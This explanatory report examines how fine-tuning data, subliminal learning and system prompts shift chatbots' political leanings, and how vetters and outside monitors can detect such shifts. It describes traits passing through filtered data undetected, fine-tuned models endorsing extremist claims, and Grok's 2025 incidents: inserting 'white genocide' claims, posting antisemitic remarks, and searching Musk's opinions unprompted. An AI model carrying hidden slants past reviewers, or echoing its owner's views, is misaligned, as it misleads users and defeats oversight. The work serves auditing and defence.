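An obvious way to check whether fine-tuning has shifted a model's politics is to give it a political test before and after. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found a problem with this method in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*. The Political Compass Test, which has other flaws as a test of language models, converts agreement with 62 statements into an economic and a social score, each from −10 to +10. The researchers fine-tuned four open-weight models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on each of eight datasets. Four of the datasets contained a lot of political text, and the other four, for the same kinds of task, did not.

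The neutral datasets moved the scores about as often as the political ones. Neutral data produced a significant shift in 26 of 32 comparisons and political data in 24, counting each combination of model, task and axis as one comparison. These counts don't measure the size or direction of the shifts, so political text may still push scores more consistently one way. Even so, they make a changed score poor evidence of what the training data contained.

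Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on even-handed answers and its economic score moves from −6 to −4. Training it on recipes might have had the same effect, so to attribute the change to the even-handed answers, the developer would also have to fine-tune a copy of the original model on a similar amount of unrelated text, then compare the two fine-tuned models with each other and with the original.

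### Economics answers that change views on crime

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used controls of this kind to study data that a company might choose for ordinary reasons. Their main experiment started with 200 technical questions about economics. Claude wrote three answers to each in dry academic prose: one from a right-leaning school of economics, one from a left-leaning school and one balanced. On the best tax base, for example, Claude argued for taxing consumption in the right-leaning answer, on the grounds that taxes on capital discourage investment. It argued for taxing capital income and wealth in the left-leaning answer, and weighed efficiency against fairness in the balanced one.

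The researchers instructed Claude to avoid parties, politicians and culture-war topics. They read every answer to check that it kept to economics and was factually defensible, and OpenAI's moderation screening accepted all the datasets. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each dataset.

Other datasets were smaller. One pair consisted of answers to 100 questions about music, which favored country in one version and hip-hop and pop in the other. Another pair covered 62 practical questions about business finance. A further set had about 50 answers on workplace policy, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, that explained individual complaints in terms of systemic inequality.

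Graham and colleagues call the resulting effect "ideological generalisation", a shift across many political topics after fine-tuning on a narrow one. They measure its breadth by asking the original and fine-tuned models about subjects that the training data did not cover. A language model scores each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left) on some dimension k, such as social values. The shift on a prompt p is:

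Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, original model)

Here s̄ₖ is the average score over repeated answers to the same prompt. The researchers average the shifts within each subject, and breadth is the range of subjects on which that average differs significantly from zero. The table gives the average shifts for some of the subjects. Negative numbers mean a move to the right.

| Subject of the test | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics | Balanced economics |
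|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Consumer preferences | −0.18 | +0.16 | −0.01 |
| Hobbies and practical skills | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

Both slanted datasets produced significant shifts on all ten political and cultural subjects in the test. The biggest rightward shift was on criminal justice, which none of the economics answers discussed. Answers to questions about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. GPT-4.1 scored the answers, and three other models rescored them. Their scores correlated with GPT-4.1's at 0.98 or more.

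Some of the effect may be shallow word association, because the training also changed choices that have nothing to do with economics. When asked to choose between physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork or stir a pot, models trained on right-leaning economics picked the right-hand, clockwise or starboard option more often than the original model did, and those trained on left-leaning economics picked it less often.

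The more realistic datasets had similar effects. The workplace answers moved GPT-4.1 left by 0.15, about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics data did, and the business-finance sets produced shifts about three-quarters as large as those from their academic counterparts. Human-written text also shifted the model. A set of 147 questions and answers published by right-leaning think tanks moved it right by 0.07, and 92 from left-leaning ones moved it left by 0.11, although these texts were openly about policy.

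### Extreme answers and the balanced control

Graham and colleagues also wrote 85 prompts to draw out hard-right views and 85 to draw out hard-left views, then scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how extreme they were. Some fine-tuned models endorsed claims about inherited racial differences in intelligence, and others defended political violence. The prompts were leading, so the scores don't measure how often an ordinary user would get such answers.

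| Training data | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Music, conservative tastes | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Music, progressive tastes | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Workplace policy | 0.07 | 0.33 |

On the hard-right prompts, the balanced economics data had exactly the same effect as the right-leaning data, so the political slant of the economics answers can't explain that rise by itself. Graham and colleagues cite earlier work in which almost any fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training, and something similar probably happened here. The music results are harder to explain this way, because the two versions answered the same questions but scored 0.65 and 0.28.

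The balanced data also moved the model's general leaning to the right, by 0.05 on average. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual answers. The model may also have simply learned to be more balanced, since the original scored 0.58, slightly left of the midpoint, and the shift brought it closer to the centre.

The Political Compass Test was misleading because it placed the model fine-tuned on balanced economics data further right than the one fine-tuned on right-leaning economics data. The original model's economic score was −8.4, the right-leaning version's was −4.0 and the balanced version's was −3.5. Forced choices between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer separated the datasets much better. The original model chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time, compared with 86% for the left-leaning version,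 59% for the balanced version and 42% for the right-leaning version.

The replication on Gemma-3, a 12-billion-parameter open-weight model from Google, also looks weaker when compared with the balanced control. Training on left-leaning economics moved the model left by 0.09 and training on right-leaning economics moved it right by 0.04, which Graham and colleagues describe as consistent in direction but smaller. But the balanced data moved it right by 0.06, more than the right-leaning data did, so on this measure only the left-leaning result clearly replicates. The forced-choice results fit their account better. The original model chose the left-leaning answer 39% of the time, compared with 32% after balanced training and 21% after right-leaning training.

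### What fine-tuning adds to the examples

A model can also pick up a slant from examples without any training, if someone puts them in its prompt. This is called few-shot prompting. Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five question-and-answer pairs from a dataset, told it to continue with the same perspective on all topics, and measured the shift. They define amplification as the difference between the two shifts:

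amplification = Δ̄(fine-tuned model) − Δ̄(few-shot model)

| Dataset and test subject | Fine-tuned | Few-shot | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics, tested on economics | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Right-leaning economics, tested on ten other subjects | about −0.2 | −0.01 | about −0.2 |
| Left-leaning economics, tested on economics | +0.24 | +0.17 | +0.07 |
| Left-leaning economics, tested on ten other subjects | +0.21 | about +0.15 | about +0.06 |

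Few-shot prompting reproduced most of the shift on economics. On other subjects, it reproduced most of the leftward shift but almost none of the rightward one. Graham and colleagues recommend it as a low-effort way to preview a dataset's effect, which is a good idea as long as nobody takes a small shift in the preview as proof that the dataset is safe. A buyer who used it to preview the right-leaning economics set would have seen an average shift of 0.01 and probably approved the set.

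Mixing in neutral data reduced both political shifts, but the rightward one more. The researchers retrained the model on each economics set combined with 200 ordinary answers on topics such as programming. The average rightward shift fell from 0.20 to 0.02 and remained significant on only two of the ten subjects. The leftward shift fell from 0.20 to 0.10 and remained significant on all ten. Mixing undid most of the rise in extreme right-wing answers but hardly changed the extreme left-wing ones. One plausible reason is that GPT-4.1 already leaned left, so the neutral examples did less to counter the leftward shift.

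Ordinary quality tests don't detect any of this. After fine-tuning on each political dataset, the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of the original.

OpenAI's moderation screening checks for things like hate and violence, so economics answers that favour free markets will pass. A political vetter would spot the slant in those answers fairly quickly, and in the workplace answers even sooner, but the music answers are more worrying. When six language models had to label the music answers and the forced-choice options as left or right, they matched the intended label 92% of the time. When the same models could give a neutral score, they often gave one to the music answers. A political classifier would probably have let much of the music dataset through, yet its conservative version produced the most extreme right-wing answers of any dataset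 in the study.

### Subliminal learning

A careful reader of the music data could at least work out what the answers have in common. In subliminal learning, one model acquires another's trait from generated text that does not mention the trait, so a reader has even less to find.

*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. A teacher with broadly harmful tendencies also passed these on through numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

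The effect depends heavily on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. Cloud and colleagues proved that a single, sufficiently small training step on any output from the teacher moves such a student towards the teacher's parameters, whatever the output is about. A simplified version of the argument, for training that minimises squared error, takes a few lines. Let Δ be the small difference between the teacher's parameters and the shared starting parameters, and let J be a table recording how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about JΔ. Training the student to match them, with step size η, changes its parameters by about ηJᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. To see whether this step points towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

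Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. The subject of the text affects only the size of the step. If the student starts from a different model, its table J is different, so the product can be positive or negative.

The proof covers one small training step and doesn't predict how much of a trait will transfer after thousands of steps. Evidence for transfer between different models is mixed, according to Gisler and colleagues. Follow-up studies have found that the trait can disappear when the system prompt in testing differs from the one in training.

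Gisler and colleagues tested whether the effect also occurs with ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and then to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the team discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words associated with the animal. They fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. As a control, they did the same with paraphrases from a model given no instruction about animals.

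The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points compared with the control, and its preference for eagles rose by 11. Preferences for elephants and wolves rose by only 2 or 3 points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. In another version, the teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences attacking them, for instance by calling them vicious bullies. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points.

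The results were strong for only two of the five animals, and the experiment used one small model as both teacher and student. Favourite animals are also much simpler than political leanings. Still, the set-up resembles how some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages before training. If the rewriting model leaned one way politically and shared a starting model with the one being trained, the trained model might pick up that leaning even from faithful rewrites.

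*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that political preferences can get past filters. It reports that a hidden liking for a named political figure survived the content filters tested, and it recommends combining provenance records with audits of the whole dataset and the trained model.

### Approving every example does not approve the dataset

A reviewer who checked the economics data one example at a time would be right to accept all 200 answers, since a reputable economist might have written any one of them. The slant comes from always choosing the answer that the same kind of economist would give.

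Small signals add up quickly. Nobody would flag an answer about music that is only 1.1 times as likely to come from a conservative as from a progressive. But if the answers are independent, 100 of them together are 1.1¹⁰⁰, or almost 14,000, times as likely to come from a conservative. A language model in training doesn't literally perform this calculation, and no one has established what causes ideological generalisation. Graham and colleagues think that the model infers what kind of person would give the answers, then answers other questions as that person might. That would explain why its answers on criminal justice shifted along with those on taxation.

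A reviewer could deal with this by judging the examples together and asking what they have in common. That would probably work for the economics data, but it wouldn't work for subliminal learning, because the paraphrases have nothing visible in common that relates to dolphins. When Gisler's team looked for words that the dolphin-loving teacher used unusually often, the most suggestive was "wave", which appeared five times in its paraphrases and once in the control's. Each use made sense in context, such as in a description of sound.

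Item-by-item review is still worth doing because it catches factual errors and crude propaganda, and it would have caught RightWingGPT's data. But it can't show that a model trained on the approved examples will have no new political leaning.

### Checking the source, the dataset and the result

The easiest alternative is to ask where the examples came from. In Graham's experiment, the instructions to Claude explicitly described the right-leaning perspective and named Milton Friedman as an example. None of this appears in the training data, but a buyer who had asked for the instructions would have quickly recognized the dataset's political slant. For generated text, a useful record would include the model that wrote it, that model's starting model, and the full system prompt. For human text, the publisher's name may be enough, as with the think tanks.

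Knowing the data's provenance also lets a vetter test the model that generated it. Gisler and colleagues suggest evaluating this source model for unwanted traits. The vetter should run it with the same instructions it had when it wrote the data, because the dolphin-loving teacher was an ordinary GPT-4.1 nano without them. All of this relies on the supplier keeping honest records. Using a source model from a different family than the model being trained should reduce the risk of subliminal learning, but the evidence is mixed, so this is not guaranteed.

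Tests of a whole dataset measure the combined effect of its examples. Few-shot prompting is one such test, with the blind spot described earlier. Fine-tuning a model on the data and examining the result is more reliable, and it takes little compute for datasets this small. Graham and colleagues trained 16 versions of Gemma-3 in about 1.3 hours on a single GPU, or roughly five minutes each. If possible, the vetter should use the model that will be deployed, since the same data had a much smaller effect on Gemma than on GPT-4.1.

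After fine-tuning, it is hard to know what to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, propose a way to discover a subliminal trait without knowing in advance what it is. They fine-tune a separate copy of the same starting model on each of several datasets, which the same teacher generated for different tasks, and record how the parameters change. The model learns different skills from each task, but the teacher's hidden trait should push the parameters in much the same direction every time.

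Averaging the changes isn't enough to isolate the trait, because the skills usually account for most of the change. The method therefore also divides by how much each direction varies from task to task:

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / |S⁻¹Δ̄|

Δ̄ is the average change in the parameters, S is the covariance matrix of the changes across datasets, and û is the estimated direction of the trait. Suppose a skill contributes 5 on average with a variance of 4, while the trait contributes 1 with a variance of 0.01. The average change points mostly towards the skill, by 5 to 1. Dividing each average by its variance gives 1.25 for the skill and 100 for the trait.

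Egan and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B and ten kinds of task, including number sequences, code and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine. Removing that direction from the fine-tuned model suppressed the animal preference with little loss of performance. When they steered the model strongly along the direction, it began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. This would let a vetter identify the hidden trait without a list of candidates.

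This method is promising, but it is far from a political audit. The experiments cover only animal preferences in one model with 7 billion parameters. The method always produces some direction, whether or not the data carry a trait, so a person has to interpret the result. A slight tilt on taxation might be harder to notice than an owl in an answer about Paris. The vetter also needs the model's parameters and several varied datasets from the same source, which a customer buying one dataset is unlikely to have.

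The remaining option is to test the trained model itself, which detects a leaning whatever its origin, provided that the questions cover the subjects where it appears. A test limited to economics would have missed the shift on criminal justice, so the questions should range well beyond the subject of the training data. Graham and colleagues chose their subjects by hand and acknowledge that they could have missed shifts elsewhere. A before-and-after comparison also needs a control model trained on neutral data in the same style, as Kamal's results and the balanced economics data both show.

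### Consistency training as a repair

If a test finds a leaning, a developer may be able to reduce it with more training. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) reward a model for treating comparable requests from opposite sides the same way, rather than trying to give it the right opinions. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 wrote a sweeping critique of Christianity on request but declined to write a similar one of Islam.

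Phan and colleagues use 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan, and two measures. For "sentiment consistency", a language model compares the answers to a matched pair of prompts and looks for differences in tone, framing and standards of proof. For "helpfulness consistency", it rates how directly and fully each answer does what the user asked. The researchers train for both at once because a model could score well on sentiment consistency alone by hedging on everything, or on helpfulness consistency alone by enthusiastically arguing whatever it was told to.

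On the prompts that train balance, the reward for an answer is:

reward = balance score × helpfulness score

The balance score is highest when an answer falls midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example on the same topic. It is multiplied by a helpfulness score, so a perfectly balanced but useless answer earns nothing. Answers to a separate set of prompts are rewarded for helpfulness alone.

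The team trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, on roughly 500 prompts of each kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers during training, and GPT-5.5 scored them in the final test.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness, on paired requests published by Anthropic | 82% | 98% |

The trained model beat every leading model in the comparison on all three measures. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the others on the first two, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. The even-handedness result is probably the most persuasive, since those requests came from another team and are worded quite differently.

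"Helpfulness consistency" is a misleading name, because it is the average helpfulness of all the answers. A model would score 50% whether it fully helped one side and refused the other or half-helped both. But if each side has the same number of prompts, a score of 95.1% means the two sides' averages are at most 9.8 points apart.

The sentiment score has more room for improvement. A score of 61.5% means the typical pair of answers still falls between "slight bias" and "no bias". The midpoint also depends on the left- and right-leaning examples, which Gemini wrote. If its right-leaning examples were milder than its left-leaning ones, the training would teach the model to treat a left-of-centre position as neutral. Phan and colleagues checked for this imbalance when choosing which model would write the examples, but they haven't tried examples written by people.

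The topics are American or Western, and each test consists of a single question and answer. The tests would therefore miss bias that emerges over a long conversation, for instance after a user mentions a political opinion in passing. A customer could also shift the repaired model again by fine-tuning it on a few hundred economics answers, so a vetter would need to repeat the tests after each new round of training.

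## System prompts: experiments and the record of Grok

A system prompt can change a chatbot's political answers without any training because the model predicts each token from all the text before it, and the system prompt comes first. If s is the system prompt and q is the user's question, the chatbot draws its answer a from the distribution

P(a | s, q)

Editing the prompt changes s but, unlike training, does not change P, the model itself. A model that has learned both sides' arguments on rent control can produce either, and an instruction to put property rights first makes one side's arguments more likely. Post-training strengthens this effect because it rewards chat models for following instructions.

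The system prompt is the easiest layer to vet by reading, since a checker needs neither a classifier nor a sample. It is also the quickest to change. One employee can add a sentence at any hour, and it will affect every conversation that starts afterwards.

### Two hundred thousand personas

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, measured how far a short description can move a model's answers. They gave seven open-weight models 200,000 one- or two-line descriptions of invented people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach, and had each model answer the Political Compass Test as each person. Software limited every reply to one of four options, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, so the models could not refuse. The descriptions were in the user's message rather than the system prompt, so the experiment approximates what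 a deployer does when writing a system prompt.

Most of the personas landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but the larger models spread them more widely. Qwen2.5's personas covered 14% of the chart with 7 billion parameters and 37% with 72 billion. Llama 3.1's coverage rose from 35% with the smaller model to 49% with the larger one.

The researchers then added either "right leaning authoritarian" or "left leaning libertarian" to every description. The table shows the average shift, in points, on each of the test's two 20-point scales. Positive numbers mean a shift to the economic right or towards authoritarian social views.

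| Model | Right-authoritarian label: economic | Right-authoritarian label: social | Left-libertarian label: economic | Left-libertarian label: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
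| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction, and mostly further than the left-libertarian label did. This may be partly because the models started out left-libertarian and had more room to move the other way. Larger models generally responded more strongly, though the two sizes of Llama 3.1 hardly differed on the economic scale. Bernardelle and colleagues do not call this a general effect of model size, since developers may also post-train their large and small models differently.

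In the left-libertarian economic column, three of the four small models moved right, so a vetter who read only the instruction would have predicted the wrong direction for them. Qwen2.5 7B moved further right with the left-leaning label than with the right-leaning one. Perhaps it responded to "libertarian", which in American usage usually means a supporter of free markets, but nobody has tested that.

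Rephrasing the request without changing its meaning moved Mistral's average social score by 1.5 points, more than the left-libertarian label had. Personas with business themes drew more right-leaning economic answers than average, and those with history themes drew more left-leaning ones. Some of these descriptions contain political hints, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a deployer who writes "you advise small-business owners" could plausibly shift a chatbot's politics without meaning to. It is unclear how much of this would carry over to ordinary conversation, because people rarely make a chatbot choose between four options.

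### Grok's instructions in 2025

The best-documented case outside the laboratory is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has its own app and replies publicly to users who tag it on X, Musk's social network. Musk has promoted it as an alternative to chatbots he considers "woke".

In February 2025, Grok had an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). An xAI co-founder blamed an employee for making the change without asking anyone.

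At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone at xAI changed the prompt again. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, sent it a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Chatbots normally vary their answers, but these replies kept making nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded them. The next day, xAI said that an unauthorised change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from editing them without review.

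xAI soon made a political change to the published prompts. Musk had complained in June that Grok was "parroting legacy media". Over the 4 July weekend, PBS reports, xAI added instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched the bot off that afternoon. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a software update late on 7 July had added old instructions to the prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours. The company said it had experimented with the instructions to find the harmful ones. It blamed three, which encouraged Grok to offend people who are politically correct, to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and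 to keep the reader engaged. According to xAI, these lines made Grok go along with extremist posts in the same thread.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* instead links the posts to the "politically incorrect" line that xAI had published a few days earlier. Both lines could have contributed, but xAI gave no figures from its experiments, so outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

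On 11 July, xAI added an instruction not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media, and on 15 July it restored a version that allowed politically incorrect answers.

In the same week, users noticed that Grok 4, a new model, often searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. When asked in an AFP test whether humans should colonise Mars, it first looked up what Musk had written on the subject, according to a report carried by SpaceDaily. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok's official instructions did not require this. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in a blog post by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked for what xAI or Musk might have said. xAI then added a line to the instructions requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis".

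### What the instructions caused

Some of the reporting on Grok's politics relied on single answers, which can't establish that its politics shifted. For example, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cites a reply that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

The New York Times made a more systematic comparison. According to The Decoder, reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API, the interface for software developers. They repeated the questions with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say under the 16 May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

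By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. Those to about a third of the questions, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left, a finding that FlowingData (2025) quotes but The Decoder's summary omits. xAI's edits therefore had mixed effects, much as the left-libertarian label did on small models.

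This design gives good evidence that the prompts caused the changes, provided that xAI didn't also update the model behind the API between tests. The published counts don't show how large the shifts were, and some small shifts could be random variation. The reporters also tested a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which suggests that the rightward tilt on X came mainly from the prompt.

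Among the incidents, the evidence is strongest for the "white genocide" replies, which started and stopped abruptly, had nothing to do with the questions, and came from a change that xAI admitted.

xAI said that the cause of the antisemitic posts was independent of the underlying language model and, in support, that the incident had affected no other service running on its models. That is good evidence that the added instructions triggered the posts, but "independent" is too strong. An instruction to match the tone of a thread contains no antisemitic text, so Grok must have learned to produce such text in training, and a model with different post-training might have refused to do so. Someone could easily check this by giving the same three lines and the same threads to several other models.

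No written instruction caused Grok's searches for Musk's opinions, so a vetter who read the whole prompt would have found no sign of them. The searches probably arose from the model's training combined with its search tool. Comparing generations of the model, such as Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, can't separate the effects of the prompt from those of training if both have changed.

### Hidden text in a 2026 election test

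In a study from October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 midterm races. It used the companies' APIs with web search on, required a single name and asked each question three times. Among the answers that named a major-party candidate, Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time and GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time (林, 2026, *AI也有政黨傾向？*). Grok refused 375 times out of 1,437. With refusals included, Grok named a Republican in 66% of its answers and GPT named a Democrat in 75%. The companies' consumer apps refused the same question.

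The researchers also repeated 30 races without web search. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of them, but Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concludes that GPT's preference is in its parameters, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and which sources it finds.

That may be right, but Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that one request to Grok's API carried about 1,240 extra tokens, enough for roughly 900 words, which the researchers could neither see nor remove. These might include advice on which political sources to trust, or only technical directions for using tools. Without reading them, nobody can say how much of Grok's Republican preference comes from search results and how much from instructions about searching.

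Hidden text of this kind is less of a problem for a comparison like the Times's. If the same hidden tokens accompany every version of the prompt, they can't explain a difference between versions, though they could make that difference larger or smaller.

### Detecting a change from outside

Outsiders who can't read a prompt may still be able to detect that it has changed. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) adapted a statistical test that Levin and colleagues had designed to check whether a service uses a particular known prompt. The test has five steps.

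1. Choose a few fixed questions. Kröger and Barkett used five open-ended ones per experiment, such as what role government should play in addressing economic inequality.
2. Put each question to the chatbot several times and store the answers. At a later date, do the same again.
3. Convert every answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
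4. Average the embeddings in each batch and measure how similar the two averages are.
5. Use a permutation test to decide whether the similarity is lower than chance would explain.

The measure in step 4 is cosine similarity. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the two averages, it is

s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (|μ₁| |μ₂|)

which equals 1 when the averages point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge.

Even an unchanged chatbot will score slightly below 1, because its answers vary at random. The permutation test estimates how far chance alone would lower the score. For each question, it repeatedly mixes the old and new answers, splits them at random into two batches and recalculates s. If nothing has changed, "old" and "new" are arbitrary labels, and the real value of s should be similar to the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which s is at least as low as the real value. If this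 happens in only 3 shuffles out of 1,000, p is 0.003. Kröger and Barkett treat a p-value below 0.05 as a detected change.

They tested the method on pairs of system prompts. In the religious experiment, the second prompt gave the model one of 20 worldviews. In the political experiment, it made the model sympathetic to a controversy or conspiracy theory, such as Pizzagate, and usually asked it to show this only indirectly. None of the five political questions mentioned the controversy or theory. Some pairs were controls with two identical prompts, so the test should find no difference between them.

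| Experiment | Model | Changes detected | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 95% |
| Religious | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 95% |
| Religious | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 98% |
| Political | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 | 100% |
| Political | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 99% |
| Political | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 98% |
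| Published Grok prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 | 100% |

These results are impressive for a method that needs only five questions and no access to the model's internals. However, the Grok result is weaker than it looks, because all 37 detections are of the same edit. Kröger and Barkett changed several lines of xAI's published prompt for Grok 4 by hand to favour a conservative Christian outlook, adding phrases such as "biblical values". A single line about political correctness might be harder to detect.

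The test also needs a baseline from before the change, because someone who starts monitoring a chatbot after its developer has tilted it will see only stable answers. An alarm doesn't show which way the answers moved or whether anyone intended the change. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a prompt can set off the test, so a harmless instruction to use more tables probably would too. After each alarm, someone has to read the answers or run a political test on them.

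Frequent monitoring creates more false alarms. At a threshold of 0.05, an unchanged chatbot that a monitor compares with its baseline every week for a year has a chance of up to

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

of setting off at least one, if the weekly results are independent. Lowering the threshold to about 0.001 brings the yearly chance back to 5%, but the test then needs more answers to detect a subtle change.

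Weekly monitoring would also miss short incidents. The instructions that xAI blamed in July 2025 were live for 16 of the 168 hours in a week, so a single check at a random time would have had about a 10% chance of happening while they were live. The check would also have had to cover the bot on X, because xAI said its other services were unaffected.

### What published prompts reveal

Publishing prompts makes some of this investigation unnecessary. Because xAI put Grok's instructions on GitHub, journalists could read the "politically incorrect" line within days, and Kröger and Barkett could base a test on a real prompt. Neither was possible for the "white genocide" replies, because xAI never released the modified prompt behind them.

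Few companies publish the system prompts of their chat products. In a 2026 blog post, Willison calls Anthropic the only major AI lab that does. Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024, and Willison has turned it into files that show what changed from one model to the next. xAI's GitHub page also lists a repository of prompts for Grok, so Willison's claim may be too strong, unless the repository is out of date.

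An outsider can use Levin's test for its original purpose, to check whether a published prompt is the one in use. The outsider puts the same questions to the public chatbot and to the same model through the API with the published prompt, then compares the answers. A significant difference means that the two setups don't match. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that they do, because the test may have had too few answers to detect one. An instruction about one candidate might also have no effect on answers to five general questions.

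The comparison works only if the API offers the same model, with the same tools and settings, as the public chatbot. Hidden tokens like those in the Convovo study would spoil it, because the version the outsider tests would contain text that the public chatbot might lack.

Asking the chatbot to recite its instructions is easier but less reliable. Willison (2025) discusses an apparent leak of the prompt for Grok 4 Heavy, a more powerful version of Grok 4. The model may have found the prompt for ordinary Grok 4 by searching the web.

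### What they leave out

The July incident exposed a bigger gap. The harmful instructions came from software that added text to the prompt, and Willison found that one of the lines xAI blamed was missing from the prompt history that xAI published on GitHub and updated by hand. Anyone who relied on that page would have missed the line. Checking the complete text that reaches the model, including everything software adds, would be safer. Companies could log that text and let an auditor inspect it, with users' private messages removed.

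Part of the text differs between users. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an experiment with 160 American ChatGPT users in the last days before the 2026 midterms. Each asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which were not told the memory setting, rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans). With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or less than a tenth of a point.

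That effect is small, and the analysis is preliminary. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. But a vetter could approve all of OpenAI's standing instructions and still not know about the slant, because the relevant text is in each user's history.

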